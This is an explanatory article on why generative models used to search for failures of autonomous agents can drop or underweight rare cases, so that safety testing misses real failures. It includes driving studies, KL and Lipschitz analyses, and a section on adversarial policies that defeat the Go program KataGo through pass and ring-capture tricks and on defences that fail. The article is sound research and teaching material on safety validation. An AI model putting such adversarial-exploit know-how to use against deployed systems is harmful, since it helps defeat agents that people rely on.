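# Rare failures missed because a generative model drops or underweights rare cases

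## How generative models are used to search for agent failures

A failure search looks for situations in which an automated agent, such as the software that drives a car, breaks a safety requirement. Engineers run these searches in simulation before release because the failures they worry about are dangerous to provoke on a road and too rare to wait for. Many take their test cases from a generative model, or generator, which is a neural network that learns from recorded examples and produces new images, traffic scenes, trajectories or texts that resemble them.

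Generative models are appealing for finding agent failures because the cases they produce look real. But a model can reproduce common situations convincingly and still generate some rare ones far too seldom, or never. If an agent's worst failures occur in those rare situations, the search can find no failures even though the agent is unsafe.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for such a search. Falsification looks for any test case that makes the system break the requirement, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure most likely to occur in the real world, and failure-probability estimation estimates how often the system would fail in use. Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted input causes a failure, but it scales badly, so engineers mostly treat large systems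 as black boxes, feeding in test cases and observing the results. They then count a system as safe once "adequate" exploration has found no failure, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as adequate.

The simplest search draws cases at random and counts failures. It needs a great many cases. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, define the failure rate μ as the probability that the agent runs into a dangerous situation under the natural variation of its surroundings. To estimate μ within a relative error ε, with a chance of at most δ of doing worse, they ask for n random samples, where

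n ≥ (1 − μ) / (μδε²).

For a failure rate of 5 in 100,000, an error of 10% and δ = 5%, the bound gives about 40 million simulations. This bound is cautious, but a sharper calculation still gives several million. This is why researchers are interested in searches that steer towards failures.

### The loop, step by step

A generator starts from a latent code, which is a list of numbers, and turns it into an output. The space of all such codes is its latent space. Nearby codes tend to give similar outputs, so a search can nudge a code and see whether the resulting case is harder for the agent. One turn of the loop goes like this:

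1. The search proposes a latent code.
2. The generator turns the code into a test case.
3. The agent acts in that case, usually inside a simulator.
4. A score records how near the agent came to failure.
5. The search uses the score to pick the next code.

The score matters more than it may seem to. A bare record of "crashed" or "did not crash" gives the search nothing to climb when almost every case ends well. For collision avoidance the usual choice is the miss distance, the closest the two vehicles came. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Collide*, give a simple worked version for a car and a simulated cyclist: the reward is minus the distance between them, plus 10 if they collide, minus 20 if the cyclist starts practically on the car's route. (Without that last term the search could win by dropping cyclists in front of the bumper.)

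*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm for the fifth step. It tests image classifiers, so the "agent" only labels images. The algorithm starts with a code whose image the classifier labels correctly and makes 25 slightly altered copies. Each copy's score is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a negative score means an error. The algorithm keeps the ten copies with the lowest scores, splices pairs of them together, adds random noise, and repeats for up to 250 rounds, doubling the noise whenever a round brings no improvement. It also clips every code to the range of values seen during the generator's training, which keeps the images plausible but restricts the search.

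The more recent *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a driving agent in the search loop. A generator places one extra vehicle in a street scene, a simulator runs the scene, and the result is scored by collisions, time to collision and closeness. The method retrains the generator to favour placements that scored well, instead of searching for individual codes. Near misses, defined as scenes in which the tested car came within three seconds of a collision, made up 1.26% of recorded scenes and 5.64% of scenes from the retrained generator. Part of this increase came from requiring the tested car to travel some distance, which raised near misses to 3.62% without any search. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 0.14% with the plain generator to 0.97% with the retrained one.

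### Why testers put a generator in the loop

A tester could skip the generator and adjust positions, speeds or pixels directly. *DreamTest* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). It searches over the environment's settings, guided by a learned predictor of failure.

The generator mainly adds realism, which matters because engineers learn little from a crash with a car that behaves like no real driver. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, trained a generator on recorded traffic and searched its latent space for scenes that make a planner crash. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where to drive. The planner collided in 27.4% of the searched scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes unmodified. In a separate test on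 a planner that simply replays a recorded drive, they compared their search with one that adjusts a single attacking car's acceleration directly. Direct adjustment made the attacking car accelerate about twice as hard and leave the drivable road more often (16.5% of cases against 10.8%).

The other reason is that a generator's code can be much smaller than the image it produces. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and one of the generators that Maryam and colleagues tested makes such a photograph from a code of 128 numbers. But another generator in the same comparison uses codes of 16,384 numbers, even for handwritten digits that have only 784 pixels.

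Using a generator also doesn't guarantee that a search will produce realistic test cases. On pictures of house numbers, with the larger of two mutation steps, one of the searches Maryam and colleagues ran produced a misclassified image from each of its 95 starting points. Human judges agreed that only 22 of the 95 images were valid house numbers, and only 4 of those still showed the original digit. Testers can get more typical images by moving codes towards their average, which is called truncation, but Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) point out in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* that this makes the images less varied.

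### The main kinds of generator

**Generative adversarial networks (GANs)** train two networks against each other. One generates samples from random codes, and the other learns to distinguish those samples from real data. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists RouteGAN, which generates critical driving scenarios, as a GAN-based testing tool.

**Variational autoencoders (VAEs)** learn to compress each example into a short code and rebuild the example from it. Training also pushes the codes towards a simple known distribution, so a tester can draw new codes and judge how unusual a given code is. The traffic model of Rempe and colleagues is a VAE.

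A **diffusion model** learns to reverse a process that adds noise to real examples step by step. After training, it can start from pure noise and produce a new example. Wu and colleagues use a diffusion model that works on compressed codes of scenes, and the image model with the 16,384-number codes also runs diffusion on compressed codes.

**Language models** produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The tester usually has no compact code to adjust, so they adjust the prompt instead. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes prompting a language model for tasks and environments in which an agent will probably fail. *AnchorDrive* (2026) pairs a language model with a diffusion model to make dangerous driving scenarios.

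### Modes, tails and what a generator can lose

A mode is a distinct kind of case in the data, such as pedestrians pushing bicycles at night. The tail is the low-probability part of a distribution, which contains the rare modes and extreme values. A generator's support is the set of outputs it can produce at all.

Mode dropping means a generator gives a mode of the real data no probability, or almost none. In underweighting, a milder problem, the generator can produce the mode but does so less often than it occurs in the real data. The table illustrates both with invented frequencies.

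| Kind of scene | Real frequency, per million | Generated frequency, per million | What happened |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary daytime traffic | 900,000 | 912,000 | Slightly overproduced |
| Night traffic, nobody on foot | 95,000 | 85,000 | Slightly underweighted |
| Pedestrian crossing at night | 4,880 | 2,999 | Underweighted |
| Pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night | 100 | 1 | Underweighted a hundredfold |
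| Large animal on the road | 20 | 0 | Dropped |

Someone who looked through a few hundred of these generated scenes would notice nothing wrong, because the common rows are nearly right and the last two rows together account for only 120 real scenes in a million. Even a tester who draws a million scenes and sees no animal cannot tell whether the generator has dropped that mode or produces it once in ten million scenes.

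### Three premises

The case against trusting an empty search of this kind rests on three claims:

1. Generators lose rare modes.
2. Serious failures lie in those modes.
3. A search through the generator inherits the loss.

The argument's three premises need separate testing, because it fails if any one of them is false. If generators kept rare modes at their true frequency, testers would only need to draw more cases to find them. If the lost modes were harmless, losing them would not matter. If a search could reach a mode that random sampling almost never does, the mode's low probability would hardly matter.

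Ding and colleagues write that most deep generative models "are not designed for generating rare events", but they are describing the models' purpose, not measuring whether the models lose rare modes. Wu and colleagues make a different complaint, that the training data contains few dangerous scenes. In the Waymo driving recordings they used, the recording car never moves in 20.44% of the logs, and in 30.39% nobody else is within ten metres at the start. They write that a generator that matches such data "inherits the same limitation as replaying logged data". Two generators trained only to imitate the recordings produced near misses in 1.35% and 1.98% of scenes, close to the 1.26% in the recordings. Even a perfectly faithful generator would therefore yield few dangerous scenes, and any loss of rare modes would add to this problem.

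Training on data other than road recordings might help a model generate rare cases that those recordings lack. Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and says the simulator can therefore produce situations its cars have never recorded, such as encountering a tornado or an elephant.

The examples from Waymo show that the model can generate such scenes, but not how often it does. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to produce failures of the vehicle under test, without imitation or an external dataset.

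There is a plausible reason to expect failures in rare modes. *VLAMotor* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, starts from the observation that a test case far from an agent's training examples is more likely to expose a distinct failure, because the agent had little guidance there. But a rare failure doesn't have to lie in a rare mode. Rempe and colleagues altered ordinary recorded traffic and exposed a planner's inability to change lanes.

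The same experiment suggests that a search inherits only some of its generator's limits. The generator's training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty for improbable codes made it hard to produce one. Rempe and colleagues therefore relaxed the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the planner, and the search then produced crashes. A search can evidently reach cases to which its generator assigns low probability, at least when someone loosens the constraint that keeps them realistic. It cannot reach cases outside the generator's support, because no code produces them.

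### A running example

As a hypothetical example, suppose pedestrians pushing bicycles at night make up 1 in 10,000 real cases, and the agent fails in half of them. This failure mode then adds 5 failures per 100,000 cases.

A tester draws 100,000 independent cases. If the generator is faithful, about ten of them belong to the mode, and the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%.

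The chance of seeing at least one of its failures is about 99.3%. Now suppose that the generator produces the mode once in a million cases, as in the table. The tester should expect a tenth of a case, and the chance of meeting the mode at all is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%,

or roughly 10%. Since the agent passes half of these cases, the chance of seeing a failure is only about 5%. In the other 95% of such searches the mode contributes no failure to the record, while the agent's real failure rate is exactly what it was before.

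More sampling would help only if the generator has not dropped the mode completely. A 95% chance of drawing at least one case from the mode requires about three million samples. At the speeds Maryam and colleagues measured for large photographs, generating that many would take about 17 hours with their GAN and 68 days with their diffusion model, not including the time to run the agent on them.

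## Deciding whether the failures that matter are rare in the data

The pedestrian pushing a bicycle is a convenient example because the failure sits in a rare mode by construction. Real failures can lie elsewhere. An agent's overall failure rate is a sum over every kind of case it meets:

failure rate = Σ (share of real cases of that kind) × (chance that the agent fails in one).

If the agent failed in one of every 18,000 ordinary daytime scenes, which make up 90% of cases, those failures would add as much to that sum as the bicycle mode does (5 failures per 100,000 cases). An agent with the daytime failure would be as unsafe as one with the bicycle failure. But in 100,000 cases from the flawed generator, the daytime failure would appear about five times and the night-time bicycle failure probably not at all. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that the failures lie in rare modes.

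### Four places a failure can lie

The table takes "perfectly faithful" to mean that a generator reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly.

| Where the failure lies | Example | What a perfectly faithful generator could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Common cases | Turning at a junction in daylight | The failure, at its real rate, through random sampling |
| Rare modes present in the data | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night | The mode at its recorded rate p, so a 95% chance of meeting it takes about 3/p random draws |
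| Rare combinations of common factors | Low sun, wet road and a cyclist, all at once | The combination, but only if the data happen to contain it |
| Cases absent from the data | A vehicle that went on sale after the recording ended | Nothing |

A combination of conditions can be missing from the data even when each condition appears often. Suppose low sun, a wet road and a cyclist each appear independently in one scene out of 50. All three then coincide in one scene out of 125,000. A set of 100,000 recorded scenes would contain each condition about 2,000 times but have a 45% chance of containing no scene with all three. If the combination is missing, a generator that copied the data set exactly would never produce it. A generator that had learned to vary the three conditions separately might, so some departure from the data is useful here.

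Cases can be missing from the data because the world has changed, because nobody recorded where they occur, or by chance. The probability that a mode with real frequency p is missing from N independent recordings is (1 − p)^N. For a one-in-a-million mode and a million recordings, that is about 37%. The probability is higher for a million frames of driving logs, because a thousand frames from one drive amount to far fewer than a thousand independent cases.

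### How rarely trained agents fail

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how long it takes to find a failure of a trained agent in two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a car round a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, the agent controls a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom, starts from a random standing pose, and fails if it falls over.

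Their guided search uses the agent's failures from early in training, when it fails often. The researchers fitted a network to those failures to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions from the task's usual distribution, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

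| Task | Random search, episodes per failure | Guided search, episodes per failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These figures are medians over five agents. On the humanoid task, random search needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, more than the agent's whole training run. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed during random testing, so it could not rank them.

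The search never left the task's own distribution, so none of these failures came from a case missing from that distribution. Guided search on the humanoid task hit a failure about once in 33 tries, so some starting poses must carry a failure risk of 3% or more. Since the average risk is only 1 in 110,000, poses that dangerous can make up at most about 3 in 10,000. By the same calculation, dangerous tracks in the driving task could be as common as 1 in 200. Some of the humanoid failures therefore occurred in rare conditions, while the driving failures may have occurred in conditions that a modest sample would contain.

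Guided search depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, repeated the approach on an agent that brakes a car on a road with a slippery patch. Over ten searches, finding a failure took an average of 30,298 episodes with random sampling, 24 with the predictor, and 6 with a small generative model fitted to past failures. But the predictor's quality varied a lot between training runs, because agents don't improve steadily and early failures can predict later ones poorly. Random search also varied widely, taking 518 episodes to find one failure and 131,188 to find another.

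Both experiments use small simulated tasks. For cars on real roads, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) estimates that a vehicle as safe as a human driver would have one fatal accident about every 100 million miles. It also uses California's 2021 reports to give a rate of about one disengagement, a handover from the automated system to the test driver, per 50,000 miles. Disengagements are thus about 2,000 times as frequent as fatal accidents would be at the human level of safety, and a tester who studies only disengagements learns little about fatal accidents.

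### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this difficulty arises because dangerous events are rare and a driving scene has a great many variables, so most data carry almost no information about danger. They call this the curse of rarity. The usual name for the difficulty is the "long tail", but they argue that the shape of the distribution is irrelevant.

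Their mathematics concerns training. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Let r be the rarity of critical events, meaning −log₁₀ of their probability. Under the theorem's assumptions,

variance of the estimate from all data ≥ 10^r × variance of the estimate that counts only critical events.

For one-in-a-million events, r is 6, so the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, which is true in terms of r, but the bound grows as 1/p in terms of the probability p. The theorem assumes that ordinary cases add nothing to the estimate on average, and that a single ordinary case shifts it about as much as a critical one. The ordinary cases then add noise that cancels out only over very large samples. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold best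 at the start of training.

The result gives a reason to expect agents to be weak where data are scarce. Liu and Feng write that in perception, common cases often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) extends the concern to AI that acts in the physical world more generally, including medical devices and robots.

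A rare outcome, such as a crash, can begin in an ordinary scene. In one of Liu and Feng's examples, misreading an object in one video frame may do no harm, but misreading it in many consecutive frames can be dangerous. Such a run of errors is far less likely than any one of them. It is a rare combination of common factors, and no picture of a single scene would look unusual.

### Perception failures found with a diffusion model

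Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, used a generator to look for failures of this third kind, where the object is ordinary and the surroundings cause the failure. They kept the pixels of a car, lorry or drone unchanged and used a diffusion model to generate a new background from a text prompt for fog, glare, snow, night or a dust storm. At each denoising step, they also adjusted the image to make an object detector do worse. The detector missed the object, mislabelled it or reported things that weren't there in 6.58% of the generated images. The failures they re-tested persisted after they changed the car's colour or the season.

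It's less clear that these failures are rare. Fog, snow and night are common in many places, and so are white cars. The 6.58% is a share of images that the method had pushed towards failure, so it isn't a failure rate for real roads. It may also rest on very few images. The study compares 76 generated car images with the original photograph, and five failures in 76 would give 6.58%. If the figure does come from those images, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 15%. Some backgrounds also contained uneven road markings or unnatural text, which a camera might never record. The study is good evidence that changing the background can make a detector fail, but weak evidence of how often such backgrounds occur on real roads.

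### Go: when an opponent picks the rare case

Unlike most road users, an opponent in the board game Go is trying to make the other side fail. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo.

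The adversary found two tricks. One gets KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead under the computer scoring rules. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. The other gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. This won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. Despite these wins, the adversary loses to amateurs.

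Ring-shaped groups hardly ever come up in ordinary games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack team's own analysis, calls them "normally very rare" but gives no count. As indirect evidence, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. After the adversary found it, one of the team, a Go expert, learned the exploit from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

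The ring positions fall between rare modes and absent cases. They occur in ordinary Go, but self-play evidently supplied too few for KataGo to learn to judge them. A generator that matched ordinary games would produce almost none, and a tester would conclude that the weakness hardly matters. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can use it to win nearly every game, so natural frequency is the wrong weight when somebody can choose the case.

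Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attacks against each, and none eliminated the vulnerability.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, without rings | 91% at 512 visits |
| Extra training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
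| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Attack from the last round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| A different network design (vision transformer) | Adapted ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then forbids the recapture it needs. That looks more like a case missing from the data than a rare one. The defended networks did stop the particular attacks they were trained against, and that training took little compute. But they still misjudged new rings of stones that a human player would barely distinguish from the old ones.

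### The objection from ordinary failures

Crash reports may give reason to doubt that rare cases deserve this much attention. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that the most frequent crash involving an automated car in the state between 2014 and 2017 was a conventional car running into the back of it. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 of human-driven vehicles, and found automated driving safer in most similar situations. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* summarises the exceptions as dawn or dusk conditions and turning, and cars turn on nearly every trip.

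These data count crashes, but a car hit from behind may have broken no safety requirement. "Turning" is also a coarse label, and it may leave out a detail that the crash depended on. Even so, the objection is partly right, because Rempe and colleagues' planner could not change lanes, which is an everyday manoeuvre.

The reply is that developers run into frequent failures early and fix them, so the failures that remain are mostly infrequent. After a million independent tests on faithful cases, the chance that a failure is still unknown is 0.005% if it occurs once in 100,000 cases, 37% if once in a million, and 90% if once in ten million.

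Wang and colleagues make the same argument about Go, where self-play tends to have already found the easy exploits. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they re-ran trained agents on the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures, although the agent still failed from other starting conditions.

The argument shows only that the surviving failures are infrequent. To conclude that they fall in rare modes, we also have to assume that agents learn common cases better because they see more of them. The curse of rarity supports that assumption but doesn't guarantee that it holds for any particular agent.

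The selection argument also applies when developers test mainly through a generator. They fix the failures it produces, and those it seldom produces survive. In the running example, a million tests with the flawed generator would have a 61% chance of missing the bicycle failure, whereas a faithful generator would produce it about 50 times. With each round of testing and fixing, failures in cases the generator seldom produces make up a larger share of those that remain, however common those cases are on the road.

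There are several situations in which the reply fails and ordinary failures come back:

- **After a new release.** The million tests were of the old agent. Wang and colleagues found that an attack which beat an early version of KataGo transferred poorly to later ones, and that the attack on the latest version transferred poorly to the early one. Retraining can remove old weaknesses and bring in new ones, including in everyday cases.
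- **After a move to a new place.** Snow is a rare mode in one city's recordings and an ordinary morning in another's.
- **When nobody notices or nobody can repair the failure.** A near miss that no sensor flags never reaches a developer, and KataGo's developer knew about the ring attack for over a year without managing to eliminate it.
- **When an opponent is looking for failures.** Past frequency then says little about future frequency.

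### Sorting the known incidents

A team can use its list of known incidents and near misses to check whether the failures that matter for its own agent are rare in the data before it spends money on a better generator.

1. Collect the incidents, with the agent's version for each. Include near misses that the agent escaped, since Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone leave out half of the information. Set aside crashes in which the agent did nothing wrong.
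2. Describe the conditions before each incident, leaving out the outcome, from a fixed list of factors such as light, weather, road layout and the other road users' behaviour. The level of detail matters a great deal, because with enough detail every scene is unique. Describe a random sample of uneventful scenes from the same list, as a control.
3. Count how often each factor, and each full combination, appears in the generator's training data. Repeat the count for the agent's training data if they differ. The agent's data help to explain the failure, and the generator's data indicate whether a search could have found it. A count of zero in N independent cases still allows a real frequency of up to about 3/N.
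4. Assign each incident to one of the four places, using a cut-off for "rare" chosen beforehand. One sensible cut-off is the frequency at which the planned number of test cases would contain fewer than three examples.
5. Compare the incidents with the control scenes. If 40% of incidents but only 2% of uneventful scenes fall below the cut-off, failures do concentrate in rare conditions. If the shares are similar, either the premise is false for this agent or the list of factors misses what matters.
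6. Choose the next test accordingly. Incidents in common cases call for plain sampling on the current version. Rare modes and combinations call for a check of whether the generator still produces them. Absent cases need a method that searches outside the data. If a learned simulator also predicts what happens next, check that it isn't too optimistic about the outcome.
7. Repeat the sorting after every major release and every move to a new area. The list holds only failures that somebody has already found, so treat the share in rare conditions as a probable underestimate.

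## Predicting which rare modes a generator will lose

Once a team knows which rare modes matter for its agent, it can partly predict which of them its generator has lost. The training data may not contain a mode, training may give it little weight, the network may be unable to produce it cleanly, and settings chosen after training may make it rarer. These causes affect different modes, and some drop a mode while others only underweight it.

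### Finite data

If a rare mode has probability p, the chance that n independent records include no example of it is (1 − p)^n. This chance depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of examples. It is about 37% with one expected example, 5% with three and 0.005% with ten.

Suppose 1,000 modes each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so that together they make up 1% of real cases. A set of 100,000 records would contain no examples of about 368 of them, one example each of another 368, and two or more of each of the remaining 264. A generator that copied those frequencies exactly would drop the first 368 modes, produce the next 368 at about the right rate, and produce the other 264 at least twice as often as they occur in reality. This calculation predicts how many modes are missing but not which ones, so a team that cares about a particular mode has to look for it in the records.

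Counting related frames as independent can make the estimate far too optimistic. The bicycle mode from the running example (1 in 10,000) would almost certainly appear in 100,000 independent frames. But if the frames came from only 1,000 drives, and each drive showed the mode either throughout or not at all, there would be a 90% chance that no frame showed it.

### The training objective

Training can still lose a mode that the data contain. A lot depends on how the training objective measures the difference between the real distribution P and the generator's distribution Q. Two standard measures are the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences:

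forward KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x) / P(x)]

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the generator's distribution matches the real one. Forward KL averages over real cases, so it becomes infinite if the generator gives a real mode no probability. Reverse KL averages over the generator's outputs, so a mode the generator never produces adds nothing, while outputs that hardly ever occur in reality add a lot.

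The invented example below has a common mode, a rare mode and a gap of implausible cases between them.

| Distribution | Common mode | Rare mode | Implausible cases | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real data | 98.9999% | 1% | 0.0001% | – | – |
| Generator that drops the rare mode | 99.9999% | 0% | 0.0001% | infinite | 0.0101 |
| Generator that underweights it a hundredfold | 99.9899% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.036 | 0.0095 |
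| Generator that keeps it but also makes implausible cases | 89% | 1% | 10% | 0.105 | 1.057 |

A generator with enough capacity could match the data exactly, which would make both forward and reverse KL zero. The difference between the two measures matters when the generator can't match the data exactly. Reverse KL for a generator that drops the rare mode is about a hundredth of that for one that makes 10% implausible cases. Forward KL is lower for the generator that makes implausible cases than for the one that drops the mode, but it is lowest for one that underweights the mode a hundredfold.

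**Likelihood training** adjusts a generator to maximise the probability of its training examples, which amounts to minimising forward KL against the training data. Language models learn this way, and VAEs use an approximation to it. Li and Malik (2018) argue in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that it effectively rules out mode dropping. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the training examples, so a near-zero probability for any of them sharply lowers it.

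That protection is weak for very rare modes. If a generator produces a mode of probability p too seldom by a factor of k, and is otherwise right, the forward KL is roughly

p (ln k − 1 + 1/k).

Generating the bicycle mode 99% less often than it really occurs raises the training loss by about 0.00036. If real traffic is 90% daytime and the generator makes it 91.2%, that error alone raises the loss by about 0.00086. Correcting this small error in the share of daytime scenes therefore reduces the loss more than twice as much as restoring the bicycle mode. Gupta and Deo (2026) likewise explain in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* that standard generators often model tails badly because training mostly fits the bulk of the data, so rare events have little influence on the result.

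**GAN training** gives a missing mode even less influence. The generator's updates depend only on how a second network, the discriminator, scores generated cases. If none of those cases shows a pedestrian with a bicycle, no score directly measures that mode. The discriminator's scores for other cases would have to reflect the mode's absence and move the generator towards producing it.

Li and Malik describe two theoretical results that suggest this often fails. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the most commonly used GAN objective minimises reverse KL minus a bounded quantity, and Arora and colleagues showed that a discriminator of realistic size cannot in general detect missing modes. But Li and Malik warn that the reverse-KL result assumes an unlimited discriminator and access to the true distribution. Reverse KL measured against a finite training set is undefined or infinite for any generator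 that produces samples outside that set. The two-mode example therefore illustrates how a GAN can drop a mode with little increase in its loss, but it doesn't prove that a given GAN will.

Experimental evidence also suggests that the objective isn't the whole cause. In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) kept the usual GAN objective but removed most of the randomness from training. They used 12,800 small images from each of three data sets, fixed one latent code per image, and compared large training batches with small ones. They then measured the average pixel difference, on a scale of 0 to 255, between real images and their nearest generated images.

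| Training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | Average distance | Average over the worst 5% of images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Batches of 3,200, fixed codes | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Batches of 50, fixed codes | 29.5 | 50.9 |
| Batches of 3,200, noise added to the codes | 32.2 | 51.3 |

With the large batches and fixed codes, nearly every real image had a close generated match, so the GANs showed almost no mode dropping. But the generator had practically memorised its training images. A tester gains little from such a generator, because replaying the original records would test much the same cases.

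Yazici and colleagues didn't vary how rare a mode was, but batch size could plausibly matter more for rare modes. The chance that a batch contains a case from the bicycle mode is 0.5% for a batch of 50 and 27% for a batch of 3,200. At the smaller size, the discriminator would train on a bicycle case only about once every 200 updates.

### Geometry

GANs and VAEs pass random noise, usually Gaussian, through a continuous network. If one noise vector produces an empty road and another produces a pedestrian with a bicycle, the output changes continuously along a path between them, and some outputs on that path may show half a pedestrian. The generator can make such outputs rare only if its output changes very abruptly between neighbouring noise vectors.

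The Lipschitz constant L measures how abruptly a generator can change: it is the largest factor by which the generator stretches the distance between two codes. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a limit that depends on L. Take any set of outputs to which the generator gives probability q. The probability that an output lies in that set or within a distance r of it is at least

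Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The theorem assumes standard Gaussian noise and a finite L, and it holds in any number of dimensions.

For the bicycle mode, suppose q is 1 in 10,000 and a band of implausible cases, L wide, surrounds the mode. At least 0.33% of all outputs must then lie in the mode or the band, so the generator makes at least 32 implausible cases for every genuine one. If it could stretch distances ten times as much, it would still make about one implausible case for every two genuine ones. Dropping the mode avoids these implausible cases. In a GAN, where the discriminator is trained to detect implausible outputs, dropping the mode may well give the generator a lower loss than keeping it.

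Salmona and colleagues also work out how large L must be for a generator to match two separate modes exactly. They take two round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ, whose centres m₁ and m₂ hold shares λ and 1 − λ of the probability:

L ≥ σ exp[ |m₂ − m₁|² / (8σ²) − (Φ⁻¹(λ))² / 2 ].

With σ = 1 and centres 10 apart, L must be at least 268,000 if the clusters are equally common. If one cluster has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a minimum of only 266. This is too low because the formula uses the midpoint between the clusters. Applying the theorem where the gap is emptiest raises the minimum to about 21,000. A rare mode is therefore easier to reach than a common one at the same distance, but it still requires an extremely steep generator.

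Designers often limit a generator's steepness. Salmona and colleagues note that constraining the Lipschitz constant makes GAN training more stable, and that well-known image GANs such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2 constrain it in the generator. They also cite work showing that VAE training limits steepness implicitly. In normalising flows, which are built from invertible steps, the support of the output must have the same topology as the support of the noise, so Gaussian noise cannot produce fully separate pieces.

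The geometric argument suggests that the rare modes at risk are the isolated ones. A generator can move gradually from light rain to heavy rain through ordinary scenes. It has no such gradual path to an object with no plausible halfway form, such as a horse in the road. If the horse has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a generator that drops it and gets everything else right misjudges the probability of any event by at most 0.0001.

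The same theorem limits how often a generator produces extreme values. If a set contains half of the generator's outputs, at most a share of 1 − Φ(r/L) of all outputs can lie farther than r from it. This limit is about 1 in 32,000 at a distance of 4L and about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion at 8L. A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare much more slowly than that. For example, if the probability of exceeding a value is inversely proportional to the value's cube, exceeding twice the value is only eight times rarer.

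A GAN or VAE with Gaussian noise must therefore underweight the far tail of any heavy-tailed quantity. This does not affect pixel brightness, which has a fixed maximum, but it could affect measurements such as the time gap between two vehicles. Increasing L moves the problem farther into the tail but does not remove it. Gupta and Deo list heavier-tailed noise as one remedy.

### Score errors in diffusion models

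Diffusion models largely avoid this limit because they turn noise into an output over many small steps. A thousand steps that each stretch distances by 1% stretch them about 21,000-fold in total, roughly what the isolated cluster required. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models reproduced separate modes with a network that itself stretched distances fairly little, while GANs and VAEs had difficulty.

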